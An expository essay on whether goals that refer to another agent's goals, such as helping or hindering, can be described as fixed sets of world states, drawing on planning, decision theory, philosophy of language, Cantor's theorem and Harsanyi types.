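# Goals that refer to other agents' goals, and whether they can be described as fixed sets of world states

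## What does it mean to describe a goal as a set of world states?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory and game theory often describe a goal by the situations that would achieve it. For most technical purposes, a traveller's goal of being in Paris is the set of possible world states in which the traveller is in Paris. An agent is anything that acts to bring about a goal, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. The description fits less easily when what one agent wants depends on what another agent wants. A good host can want the guests to eat whatever they would most enjoy without having a particular dinner in mind, and a spiteful neighbour can want the plans next door to fail, whatever they are.

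### States, goal sets and utility functions

A *world state* is a complete description of the world at the level of detail a model uses. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives an example in which a person is inside or outside a house, has the keys or does not, and faces a door that is locked or open. These three yes-or-no facts make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 world states. The model leaves out everything else, such as the weather and the colour of the door. The person wants to be outside with the keys, which is true in two of the eight states, one with the door locked and one with it open. Those two states make up the *goal set*, the set of world states in which the agent's goal is achieved.

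A short condition can define the set without listing every state. A planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions, usually receives a condition such as "outside and holding the keys", and the set contains every state that meets it, whatever else is true in that state. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of a man who wants to be at work. He might drive, walk or call a taxi, and where his car ends up depends on which he chooses, but every state in which he is at work satisfies his goal.

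The modeller chooses what a state records. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a delivery robot whose world has 64 states. Each state combines the robot's location (one of four places) with four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot has coffee, whether it is carrying mail, whether more mail is waiting, and whether Sam, who works in one of the offices, wants coffee. The last fact makes a person's desire part of the state. From here on, unless stated otherwise, "world state" is used in its plain sense, which leaves out what agents want.

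Decision theory starts from preferences instead of goals. An agent ranks the possible outcomes, and a *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When a plan might lead to several outcomes, the agent compares plans by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A goal set is the special case in which the function takes only two values. For a goal set G, let

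u(s) = 1 if the state s is in G, and u(s) = 0 if it is not.

States outside G then add nothing to the average, so a plan's expected utility is the probability that it ends in G. Wellman and Doyle (1991) observe in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that any two values can replace 1 and 0, as long as success gets the higher one. With a high value h and a low value l, expected utility is l + (h − l) × P(G), where P(G) is the probability of success, so the plan most likely to succeed still has the highest expected utility.

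Conversely, according to Haddawy and Hanks (1998) in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, two-valued utility functions are the only ones for which a plan more likely to reach the goal always has higher expected utility. For example, suppose two states both satisfy the goal, but the agent values one at 10 and the other at 1, with failure at 0. A plan with an even chance of reaching the first state or failing has an expected utility of 5. A plan certain to reach the second has an expected utility of only 1, although it is more likely to achieve the goal. If we describe an agent by a goal set, we therefore assume that the agent is indifferent among all the states inside the set, and among all those outside it.

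That is a strong assumption about anyone's motives, and Wellman and Doyle doubt that it often holds. They give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The states that satisfy this goal differ in how good the bananas are, how long they took to get and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way, and the monkey presumably cares about all of this. Haddawy and Hanks object that if a robot is sent for three library books and one is out on loan, this model treats bringing the other two as just as complete a failure as bringing none. Both objections are fair, and both papers propose richer models. But the difficulty with the host and the neighbour arises even for all-or-nothing goals, so the simpler model is better for studying it.

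### What the description is good for

Planning researchers have mostly kept the all-or-nothing version. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996 and found 67 papers that reported an algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if it ended in a goal state and failed otherwise. Recent papers such as *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) and *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) use the same definition. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that goal states are also the simplest goals in control theory and in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error.

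One attraction of describing a goal as a set of states is that anyone can check for success by looking at the state. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002) give an example in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*. A hungry cat sees food on a table and plans to reach it by jumping onto a chair and then the table. Someone moves the chair while the cat is on it. The cat plans a new route by way of a shelf, finds food on the shelf, and eats there. If its goal had been the routine of jumping to the table, it would have had to carry on past the food. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have completed its plan and still gone hungry. Many agent programs of the time stored goals only as routines. Winikoff and colleagues argue that without a description of the state to be reached, such programs could not check whether a goal had already been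 achieved, had become impossible, or was interfering with another goal.

A goal set also helps guide a planner's search. In the house example, a planner can start from the initial state, try actions such as getting the keys, opening the door and leaving, and test each new state until it finds one in the goal set. It can also work backwards, looking for actions whose effects supply part of the goal condition. Haddawy and Hanks contrast this with a planner that can only compare two finished outcomes by the agent's preferences. That planner has to build two whole plans, work out everything each might lead to, discard the less preferred one and begin again, with no information about how to repair a bad plan.

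Two agents' goals conflict when their goal sets do not intersect, because no state then satisfies both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine a husband and wife who share one car and each need to get to work. Each would do best alone by taking the car, so their preferred plans conflict. Their goals do not, because he can drop her off and drive on, which leaves both at work. An overlap between the sets shows only that some state would satisfy both goals. Reaching that state may take one agent more effort than acting alone would, as the detour does for the husband, and there may be no plan that reaches it.

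Game theory usually gives each player a numerical payoff for every outcome. Payoffs are more general than goal sets because they can take any number of values, not just two. *Multiagent Framework*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, places most interactions between two extremes: agents that share a single utility function, and agents of which one can win only if the other loses. When players recognise only two levels of success, goal sets are enough to describe what they want. In a Boolean game, as *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) describes it, each player controls some yes-or-no variables, all players set their variables at once, and a player is satisfied if the combined result makes that player's logical formula true. The formula is a compact description of the player's goal set. *Boolean Hedonic Games*, by Aziz, Harrenstein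 and colleagues (2015), treats the forming of coalitions in a similar way, with players who sort the groups they might join only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

### Goals about histories

Some goals concern more than the final state. A guard who has to keep a door locked all night has failed if it was open for a minute, even if it is locked by morning. Haddawy and Hanks mention deadlines, goals to maintain a condition over a period, and prevention goals, which require one thing to happen without another happening in the meantime.

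Goals can still be described as sets if the sets contain histories instead of single world states, where a *history* is a whole sequence of world states from beginning to end. A goal is then the set of histories that satisfy it, and two goals conflict when no history belongs to both sets. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff define goals in roughly this way in *Goals in Agent Systems* (2008). An achievement goal is the set of histories in which some condition eventually holds, and a maintenance goal is the set in which it always holds. Such goals are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses a version for histories of finite length. Richens and colleagues build their goals by attaching a time condition to a set of goal states, such as that the agent must reach one of them at the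 next step or at some point in the future.

Goals in games can also be described as sets of histories instead of sets of states. *Games on Graphs* (2024) describes games in which two players move a token between positions, the current position determines whose turn it is, and the winning condition is a set of infinite sequences of positions. Because replacing states with histories changes so little, examples with end states can represent both.

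### Goals that refer to someone else's goal

An *other-referring goal* is a goal whose content mentions another agent's goal, as "Ben gets what he wants" does. A goal doesn't qualify just because pursuing it affects someone else. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's stories, the wife takes the car to a baseball game, which empties the garage where her husband wants to do carpentry. She has helped him, but his carpentry was not part of her goal. Chess opponents don't need other-referring goals either. Each wants to checkmate the other's king, and the rules determine which positions count as checkmate before the game starts, so a player can pursue that goal without considering what the opponent hopes to achieve.

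van Riemsdijk and colleagues remarked in 2008 that work on agent programs had seldom dealt with goals about other agents. Their own example is an agent that wants another agent to believe something. There the content of the belief is fixed from the start. An agent that wants another's goal to succeed or fail has to take the content from the other's mind.

The clearest kinds are *helping*, in which one agent wants another to achieve its goal, and *hindering*, in which it wants the other to fail. A third kind is *outdoing*, as when a younger sister wants to beat her brother at whatever he is trying to be good at. She will take up the violin if he does and switch to swimming when he does. What counts as success for her changes with his goal, but she may not mind if he does well, as long as she does better.

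*Matching* means wanting to choose what others choose. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three judges vote for contestant A or B, and the majority decides. The first judge wants A to win. The other two only want to have voted for the winner, whoever that is. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) calls such judges "Keynesian agents", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to entrants in a newspaper contest trying to pick the faces that most other entrants would pick.

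If the possible outcomes are just "A wins" and "B wins", the first judge's goal set is {A}. The second judge wants to be on the winning side, and that goal can't be described this way, because whether a win for A satisfies it depends on how the judge voted. Hedges and colleagues point out that it can be described if the outcome includes everyone's votes. Three votes can combine in eight ways, and the second judge is on the winning side in all but ABA and BAB, so the other six form an ordinary goal set. But somebody has to sort the combinations by hand, and twenty judges would produce more than a million. The finished list also doesn't show that the judge wanted to be on the winning side. This goal refers only indirectly to what the other judges want. It refers directly to their votes, which are events that a fuller record of the outcome can include.

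### Ana, Ben and four end states

Suppose an interaction between two people, Ana and Ben, will end in exactly one of four world states, labeled 1 to 4 in no particular order. Ben has a goal of the ordinary kind, and it is {1,2}, {1,3} or {4}. These are his *candidate goals*, the goals he might have as far as Ana knows. If his goal is {1,2}, he succeeds if the interaction ends in state 1 or state 2, and he doesn't mind which. None of the four states contains any record of what Ben wants, so state 1 is the same state whether he hoped for it or dreaded it.

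Ana has no preference of her own among the four states. In one version of the example she is a *helper*, who wants Ben to achieve his goal, whatever it is, and in the other she is a *hinderer*, who wants him to fail, whatever it is. If Ben's goal is {1,2} and the world ends in state 2, Ana succeeds as a helper but fails as a hinderer, because as a hinderer she needed state 3 or state 4.

Suppose an onlooker knows that Ana is a helper, but not which of the three goals Ben has, and sees the world end in state 2. Can the onlooker tell whether Ana achieved her goal? If Ben's goal is a set such as {1,2}, we can tell whether he achieved it by checking whether the end state is in the set. Is there a set of end states, fixed before anyone learns Ben's goal, that would let us do the same for Ana? If so, everything planners and game theorists do with goal sets also applies to her goal, and Ben could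 tell whether a hinderer's goal conflicts with his own by checking whether the two sets overlap. Otherwise, her goal needs a different kind of description.

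## Why can no single set of states describe a goal that refers to an unknown goal?

Suppose an onlooker knows that Ana is a helper but doesn't know what Ben wants. If the world ends in state 2, the onlooker can't tell whether Ana achieved her goal. She did if Ben wanted {1,2}, but not if he wanted {1,3} or {4}. The same is true of every other end state, because each of the four states belongs to at least one of Ben's candidate goals and lies outside at least one other. But we can say exactly how Ana's success depends on what Ben wants, and use this to prove that no fixed set of states describes her goal.

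### The goal rule

A *goal rule* is a function f that takes Ben's goal and returns the set of end states in which Ana achieves hers. Let S be the set of all four states and G be Ben's goal. If Ana is a helper, f(G) = G. If she is a hinderer, f(G) = S ∖ G, the set of states not in G.

| Ben's goal | Ana's goal set as a helper | Ana's goal set as a hinderer |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | {1,2} | {3,4} |
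| {1,3} | {1,3} | {2,4} |
| {4} | {4} | {1,2,3} |

Other goals that refer to someone else's goal have rules of the same form. For the sister who wants to outdo her brother, f takes his goal of playing the violin well and returns the states in which she plays it better than he does.

Let C be the set of candidate goals. A fixed set T *represents* f over C if T contains exactly the states in which Ana succeeds, whichever candidate turns out to be Ben's goal. In symbols, T = f(G) for every G in C. The central result is then:

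**A fixed set represents f over C if and only if f(G) is the same set for every G in C.**

If a set T represents f, then T = f(G) and T = f(H) for any two candidate goals G and H, so f(G) = f(H). Conversely, if f returns the same set for every candidate, that set represents f.

If Ana is a helper or a hinderer, a fixed set can represent her goal only if Ben has just one candidate goal, because two different candidate goals always give her two different goal sets. This is obvious for a helper. It is true for a hinderer because two sets that leave out the same states must be the same set. Even if Ana could rule out {4}, she would still have two different goal sets. More generally, four states can form 16 sets, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible goal rules for three candidate goals, and fixed sets can represent only 16 of them.

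### Can a less exact set do the job?

The definition is strict because T must classify every state correctly under every candidate goal. A set that meets a lower standard might still be useful.

Neither the intersection nor the union of Ana's three sets describes her goal as a hinderer. The intersection would contain only the states in which she is sure to succeed, but no state is in all of {3,4}, {2,4} and {1,2,3}. States 2, 3 and 4 each belong to two of the sets, but each also achieves one of Ben's candidate goals. The union contains every state in which she might succeed, which is all of {1,2,3,4}. A goal that every state satisfies doesn't help a planner choose between states, and we would have to say that Ana had succeeded even when Ben got what he wanted.

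Another option is to assume that Ben has his most likely goal. Suppose this is {1,2}, so we describe Ana's goal as {3,4}. If Ben actually wants {1,3}, we will be wrong about two of the four states. We will count state 3 as a success for Ana although Ben has got what he wants, and state 2 as a failure although she has stopped him. If he wants {4}, we will be right only about state 3.

We can also look for the fixed set that is wrong least often. Four end states and three candidate goals make twelve cases, and the best set, {2,3,4}, is right in eight of them. It includes the three states in which a hinderer succeeds under two of the three goals, and leaves out state 1, in which she succeeds only if Ben wants {4}. Yet {2,3,4} isn't Ana's goal set under any of the three goals. A set chosen this way, perhaps with more weight on the likelier goals, could help her decide what to do while she is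 uncertain, but nobody could use it to check whether she had succeeded.

### When a fixed set does exist

The intersection isn't always empty. If Ana the hinderer could rule out {4} as Ben's goal, her remaining goal sets would be {3,4} and {2,4}. Both contain state 4, so she could aim for it without knowing which of the other two goals Ben had.

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, describe hinderers who look for something similar. In their main example, police want to stop a terrorist from leaving a city. They know that she will leave by bus, train or plane, but not which. If they try to prevent all three escapes at once, the problem has no solution. Pozanco and colleagues therefore look for *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for reaching a goal. On one of their maps, the terrorist has to cross the same three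 squares to reach either the bus station or the train station. A police control on any of those squares would stop her from reaching either station, but not the airport. The police must get there before she crosses, and she must be unable to remove the control.

A shared landmark gives a hinderer a fixed target, but that target is narrower than the hinderer's goal. If the terrorist planned to leave by bus and there are no buses that day, the police get what they wanted without setting up a control. Similarly, if Ben's goal is {1,2} or {1,3}, Ana can safely aim for state 4, but {4} doesn't represent her goal, because if Ben wants {1,2}, she also succeeds in state 3. Reaching a state in the intersection is sufficient but not necessary for her to succeed under every candidate goal.

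A fixed set can represent a goal exactly only if the goal rule returns the same set whatever the other agent's goal is, and some goal rules do. Suppose Ana wants Ben to lack whatever he needs to achieve his goal, which might be to move house, deliver a piano or take his bicycles to the coast. He needs the van for all three, so the rule always returns the set of states in which he doesn't have the van. Ana's goal still refers to Ben's, but we can check whether she has achieved hers without knowing his.

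A fixed set can also exist because the states that distinguish Ben's possible goals can't occur. If the world could end only in state 1 or state 4, it wouldn't matter whether Ben's goal was {1,2} or {1,3}, since only state 1 could satisfy either one, but it would still matter whether his goal was {4}.

### Why a utility function fails too

A utility function that gives each of the four states a different value doesn't solve the problem, because how Ana ranks states 1 and 4 depends on Ben's goal. She wants to hinder him, so she prefers state 4 if he wants {1,2} or {1,3}, and state 1 if he wants {4}.

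A fixed utility function u gives each state one number. If u(4) is higher than u(1), the ranking is wrong when Ben wants {4}. If u(1) is higher, the ranking is wrong when he wants {1,2} or {1,3}. If the two are equal, it is wrong in all three cases, because Ana is never indifferent between the two states. A fixed ranking could work if Ben's goal changed only how strongly Ana preferred one state to another, but here his goal reverses her preference.

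Ana's goal rule lacks what decision theorists call *preferential independence*. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines one feature of an outcome as preferentially independent of the others if a person ranks its possible values in the same order whatever the other features are. In the paper's example of a preference without this property, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so nobody can rank the wines without knowing the soup. The diner also prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, so the best and worst of the four possible dinners both include white wine. Boutilier and colleagues record such preferences in a table that ranks the wines separately for each soup. Ana's goal rule is the same kind of table, with one row for each goal Ben might have.

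Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty does not allow such reversals. Savage separates outcomes, which the agent cares about, from facts that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. One of his axioms, called State Neutrality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, requires the agent to rank the outcomes in the same order whichever of those facts are true. In Ana's case, the outcomes are the four end states and the uncertain fact is Ben's goal. She breaks the axiom because her ranking of the end states changes with Ben's goal.

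That doesn't make her irrational. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend who prefers lemonade in hot weather. How good each drink is may also depend on whether the friend who shares it loves lemonade or cocoa. Such a person can satisfy State Neutrality if we describe the outcomes in more detail, as "lemonade in hot weather" instead of just "lemonade". For Ana, we would have to include Ben's goal in the end state, which changes what we mean by a world state.

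### Two ways to want Ben's goal to fail

The sentence "Ana wants Ben's goal to fail" can be true in two ways. Suppose Ben's goal is {1,2}, and in both of those states a new road runs past Ana's house. Ana might want state 3 or state 4 because she hates the road. She would then want the same thing whatever Ben wanted, and she may not even know that he is in favour of the road. Or she might not care about the road and just want Ben to fail. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") and the second *de dicto* ("about what is said").

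W. V. Quine drew the distinction in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), where he called the two readings relational and notional. Someone who says "I want a sloop" may have a particular boat in mind, or may want only what Quine called "relief from slooplessness". When we spell the two readings out, the difference is in what comes inside the wish. Either there is a certain sloop that I wish to have, or I wish that there were some sloop that I had. For Ana the two readings are:

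- *De re*: there is a set G that is Ben's goal, and Ana wants the world to end outside G.
- *De dicto*: Ana wants the world to end outside whatever set is Ben's goal.

If Ben's goal is {1,2}, the Ana who hates the road has the goal set {3,4}, and that set describes her goal completely. If Ben's goal were {4} instead, she would still want state 3 or 4 and would be content to see Ben succeed in state 4, but the hinderer would now want state 1, 2 or 3. So only the hinderer's de dicto goal lacks a fixed set.

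The distinction also affects which words we can swap. If Ben's goal is {1,2}, then "Ben's goal" and "{1,2}" name the same set, and in most sentences we can replace one with the other. For example, if Ben's goal contains two states, so does {1,2}. But if Ana is a hinderer who wants Ben's goal to fail, it doesn't follow that she wants {1,2} to fail. She may think his goal is {4} and hope for state 2.

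Quine called this *referential opacity*. In his best-known example, Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously several times, and believes that he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a pillar of the community at the beach, and is sure that he is not a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, so we cannot say whether Ralph believes that the man is a spy without choosing how to describe him. Quine held that wishing and striving are opaque in the same way as believing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* traces the problem to an 1892 paper by Gottlob Frege.

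Ana could be in a position like Ralph's. Suppose she wants to hinder Ben and help her friend Carla, and doesn't know that both of them want {1,2}. Hindering Ben requires state 3 or 4, and helping Carla requires state 1 or 2, so she can't do both. But she hasn't contradicted herself, because if Carla had wanted {1,3}, state 3 would have satisfied both wishes.

The swap goes wrong because it replaces the whole goal rule f with {3,4}, which is only the rule's value for the goal Ben actually has, {1,2}. The rule also covers the goals he might have had. f itself is not opaque, since f({1,2}) is {3,4} however we refer to {1,2}.

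Philosophers still disagree about how to analyse the de re reading of these reports, but Quine had no objection to the de dicto reading, which is the one that matters for helpers and hinderers. Quine thought it made no sense to say, in ordinary logic, that there is someone of whom Ralph believes "he is a spy", because whether a person fits a condition shouldn't depend on how we describe the person. He instead treated such a belief as a three-way relation between Ralph, Ortcutt and the attribute of being a spy. Michael Nelson sets out several replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*. One is that Ralph's belief may be directly about Ortcutt, however Ralph thinks of him, in which case the simpler analysis in ordinary logic works.

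The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the same distinction in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, and he means this de dicto. If the system buys apples because it thinks the person likes them, but the person prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. In terms of the goal rule, the system has a helper's rule but is wrong about the person's goal. A system that wanted to buy apples whatever the person wanted might behave identically in this case, but it would have a different goal.

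Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, discuss the widely held view that if someone wants p, the worlds that satisfy the desire are exactly those in which p is true. On this view, the de dicto reading gives a fixed set of possible worlds, namely those in which Ben fails. This doesn't conflict with the result about fixed sets of states, because a possible world in the philosophers' sense includes everything, including what Ben wants, which states 1 to 4 leave out.

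Grant and Phillips-Brown reject the view for a different reason. In their example, Millie says she wants to drink milk but doesn't drink the milk in the refrigerator because it has gone off. They argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so not just any milk would satisfy Millie's. Booth (2023), in *Underspecifying desires*, similarly argues that what we say a person wants may be necessary for satisfying the desire without being sufficient. Ana, a hinderer, may likewise want Ben to fail, but not by being run over by a car. We can correct the description of Millie's desire by changing "drinks milk" to "drinks fresh milk", which gives us another fixed set. But we can't correct the description of Ana's goal by choosing the end states more carefully if they still leave out Ben's goal.

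### A comparison with the word "I"

If Ana and Ben each say "I am hungry", they use the same words with the same meaning, but Ana is talking about herself and Ben about himself. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The *character* of a word is the rule that speakers of the language know, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The *content* is what the speaker says on a particular occasion. Kaplan represents character as a function from contexts to contents, and the content of a sentence as a function from circumstances to truth values. Circumstances are the possible situations in which we might ask whether the statement is true. Many philosophers have adopted this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on words like "I".

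We can work out whether Ana has succeeded in two similar steps:

- Character + context → content. Content + circumstance → true or false.
- Goal rule + Ben's goal → goal set. Goal set + end state → success or failure.

The comparison helps to explain how Ana can have the same goal in two interactions while her goal set differs. It also suggests that we should use her goal, rather than her goal set, to predict what she will do. Kaplan quotes an example from the philosopher John Perry. If you and I each think "a bear is about to attack me", we both curl up and keep still, although our thoughts are about different people. But if we both think that the bear is about to attack me, I curl up and you run for help. People behave alike when their thoughts share a character, even if the contents differ. Similarly, two hinderers with different opponents may have goal sets with no state in common, but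 both will try to find out what their opponents want. Someone who simply likes states 3 and 4 has no such reason to find out what Ben wants, even when a hinderer facing Ben has the same goal set.

The comparison also applies when people don't know what they are referring to. Kaplan imagines a kidnapped heiress, locked in the trunk of a car, who thinks "it is quiet here now". Her thought is about a particular place and time, though she can't say which. Similarly, Ana's goal set depends on what Ben wants, not on what she believes he wants.

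The comparison with "I" fails when we consider situations other than the actual one. For Kaplan, the rule for "I" determines whom the speaker is talking about, but it isn't part of what the speaker says. If Kaplan says "I do not exist", what he says would be true in any circumstance where Kaplan doesn't exist. Nobody is speaking in some of these circumstances, so we shouldn't look for the speaker in each one. If Ana's goal worked like this, Ben's actual goal of {1,2} would give her the goal set {3,4}, and we would keep using {3,4} even when asking what would have satisfied her if he had wanted {4}. That is right if Ana hates the road, but if she wants to hinder Ben, we have to look up his goal again in each situation we consider.

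In Kaplan's terms, the hinderer's reference to Ben's goal works more like a description such as "the winner of the race" than like "I". The description has the same content on every occasion, but it picks out different people depending on how the race goes. Ben's goal is then part of the circumstance as well as the context, two things Kaplan insists on keeping apart. His example is "I am here now", which is true whenever someone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. The comparison with "I" is therefore safest when we take Ben's goal as settled and ask only which end states would satisfy Ana.

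## Does adding the other agent's goal to the world state restore a fixed set?

The proof that no fixed set describes Ana's goal depends on leaving Ben's goal out of the world state. But Ben's goal is a fact about the world, so the state could include it. In Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot example, the states record whether Sam wants coffee. If we record Ben's goal in the same way, one fixed set describes Ana's goal.

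### Pairs of a state and a goal

An *enlarged state* is a world state together with a record of what the other agent wants. We can write it as a pair (s, g), where s is one of the four end states and g is Ben's goal. With three candidate goals there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. If Ana is a hinderer, she succeeds in the pairs where s lies outside g:

H = {(s, g) : s is not in g}.

The table shows who succeeds in each of the twelve pairs.

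| End state | Ben wants {1,2} | Ben wants {1,3} | Ben wants {4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Ben | Ana |
| 2 | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Ana |
| 4 | Ana | Ana | Ben |

H contains the seven pairs marked "Ana", and we can list them without knowing which goal Ben has. The other five pairs are Ana's goal set as a helper.

The same method represents any goal rule f as the set of all pairs (s, g) in which s is in f(g). The twelve pairs have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, one for each possible goal rule with three candidate goals. The sixteen rules that a fixed set of plain states can represent are those whose pairs fill whole rows of the table, because Ben's goal makes no difference under those rules.

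A fixed utility function also works again, giving 1 to the pairs in H and 0 to the rest. Adding Ben's goal to the world state is the same repair as replacing "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather". Ana ranks "state 4 when Ben wanted {1,2}" above "state 4 when Ben wanted {4}", and learning Ben's goal doesn't change that ranking.

We should therefore accept the objection. Whether a goal can be described as a fixed set of states depends on what the states record, including for many goals that don't involve other people. For example, if a model's states record which coat someone is wearing but not the weather, no set of those states describes the goal of wearing the right coat for the weather.

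### What the larger description costs

An onlooker can no longer tell whether Ana succeeded from the final world state alone. If the world ends in state 2, three of the twelve pairs remain possible, and Ana has succeeded in two of them and failed in the third. To find out which pair is actual, the onlooker has to ask Ben what he wanted or infer it from what he did.

Adding the other agent's goal to the world state also makes it harder to tell whether two goals conflict. Suppose Ben's goal is {1,2}. As a set of pairs, it contains the six pairs whose end state is 1 or 2, and three of them are also in H: (1, {4}), (2, {1,3}) and (2, {4}). Ben doesn't want {1,2} in any of those three pairs, so the overlap doesn't show that both people could get what they want, as it normally would. To get the right answer, we have to look only at the column for {1,2}, which amounts to using the goal rule again.

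A planner has a similar difficulty, since most of Ana's actions affect only the end state. Without Ben's goal, the planner can't determine which column it is in or when to stop searching. Under H, Ana can also succeed by changing what Ben wants. If his goal switches from {1,2} to {1,3}, state 2 changes from a failure to a success for her, but we may not want to count that as hindering him.

The modeller must also list in advance everything Ben might want. If he wants {2,3}, none of the twelve pairs describes the situation. Listing all 16 subsets of the four states would give 4 × 16 = 64 pairs, but the delivery robot's world has 64 states, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible goals, more than 18 quintillion. Poole and Mackworth need only one yes-or-no fact about Sam because they consider only whether Sam wants coffee.

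### Why the list can never be complete

So far Ben's candidate goals have all been sets of plain states. But people also have goals about what they and others want. A smoker may want to stop craving cigarettes, and Ben may want Ana to lose interest in him. We can describe goals like these as sets of enlarged states. To allow for everything Ben might want, it seems we should count any set of enlarged states as a possible goal for him.

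The 64 pairs have 2⁶⁴ subsets. If each subset is a goal Ben might have, we need 4 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁶⁶ new pairs to record those goals. These have 2 to the power 2⁶⁶ subsets, all of which are further possible goals. However many times we repeat this, there are more possible goals than pairs to record them, because a set of n things has 2ⁿ subsets, which is always more than n.

Infinite sets don't help, because Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Let W be the set of enlarged states and Γ the set of goals Ben might have. W contains at least one state for each goal in Γ, so W has at least as many subsets as Γ does. If every subset of W were a goal in Γ, Γ would have at least as many members as subsets, which is impossible.

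Cantor's proof also identifies a goal that must be missing. For each enlarged state w, let h(w) be the goal Ben has in w, so that he succeeds in w if w is in h(w). Now consider

D = {w : w is not in h(w)}.

Suppose that D is Ben's goal in some enlarged state d, so that h(d) = D. If d is in D, then by the definition of D it is not in h(d), which is D. If d is not in D, then it is not in h(d), so by the same definition it is in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ben can't have the goal D in any enlarged state, however long the modeller's list is.

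D contains exactly the enlarged states in which Ben fails to get what he wants, so it is Ana's goal as a hinderer. Ana can have this goal without contradiction because these states don't record what she wants. If Ben had this goal, he would get what he wanted exactly when he failed to get it. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* builds on work by William Lawvere and derives Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the same simple scheme.

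Economists run into this problem when they study preferences that depend on other people's preferences. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2020) model how preferences evolve alongside the ability to deceive. In one extension of the model, a player's preferences can depend on the opponent's type, which includes the opponent's preferences. Allowing every preference of this kind would make the definition circular and the set of types too large, so Heller and Mohlin choose a set of preferences in advance. Even with this restriction, they find stable populations in the Hawk-Dove game, where two players each choose whether to fight over a resource or give way, in which each type is disposed to cooperate only with its own type.

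### Limiting what Ben can want

A modeller can allow every goal that can be stated in a particular language, instead of choosing goals one by one. If the language has a finite vocabulary, we can put all its sentences in a numbered list, so an infinite set of enlarged states can be large enough to cover them. This solves the problem of size, but Ben still can't have D as his goal. The language can describe D if it has the word "not" and can express "Ben gets what he wants". The modeller must therefore either use a language too weak to describe D or accept that Ben cannot have every goal the language can describe.

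Another approach builds goals in levels. Goals at level 0 concern only plain states, goals at level 1 can also concern other people's level-0 goals, and so on. All of Ben's candidate goals are at level 0, and Ana's goal of hindering him is at level 1. If Carla wants Ana to fail, her goal is at level 2. No goal can refer to goals at its own level, so the contradiction never arises.

The drawback is that Ana can no longer want Ben to fail at whatever he wants, with no limit on what that might be. If her goal is at level 1, it covers only what Ben might want at level 0. If Ben wants Carla to succeed at whatever ordinary plans she has, his goal is at level 1, and Ana would need a level-2 goal to hinder him. Whatever the level of Ana's goal, Ben could have a goal that hers can't refer to.

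### Harsanyi's types

Game theorists met a similar regress in the 1960s when they tried to describe players' beliefs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered games in which the players don't know each other's payoff functions. Player 1's best move depends on what player 2 is likely to do, and therefore on what player 1 thinks player 2 wants. But player 2's move depends on what player 2 thinks player 1 wants, so player 1 needs an opinion about that too, and so on without end. Harsanyi believed this regress was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with such games.

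His solution was to replace the regress with a lottery held before the game. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. The lottery determines each firm's costs and resources, and therefore its payoff function, as well as how much it knows about its competitor. Together these make up the firm's *type*. Both firms know how likely each combination of types is, but each learns only its own type. A firm can then work out the probability of each type its competitor might be. Since each of those types has beliefs of its own, a single table of probabilities determines what each firm believes, what it believes the other believes, and so on. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, considers the great strength of types to be how easily they represent beliefs about beliefs.

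We can describe Ana and Ben in the same way. Ben has three types, one for each candidate goal, and Ana has two, helper and hinderer. In Harsanyi's notation, a player's payoff can depend on every player's type and on what the players do, so we can give Ana the hinderer a payoff of 1 if the final world state is outside the goal for Ben's type, and 0 otherwise.

The size argument doesn't rule out such a model, because types are only labels. The modeller chooses the labels, then gives each one a payoff function and beliefs about the other player's label. Not every possible payoff function needs a label, so two or three types may be enough. But the modeller still has to decide in advance what Ben might want.

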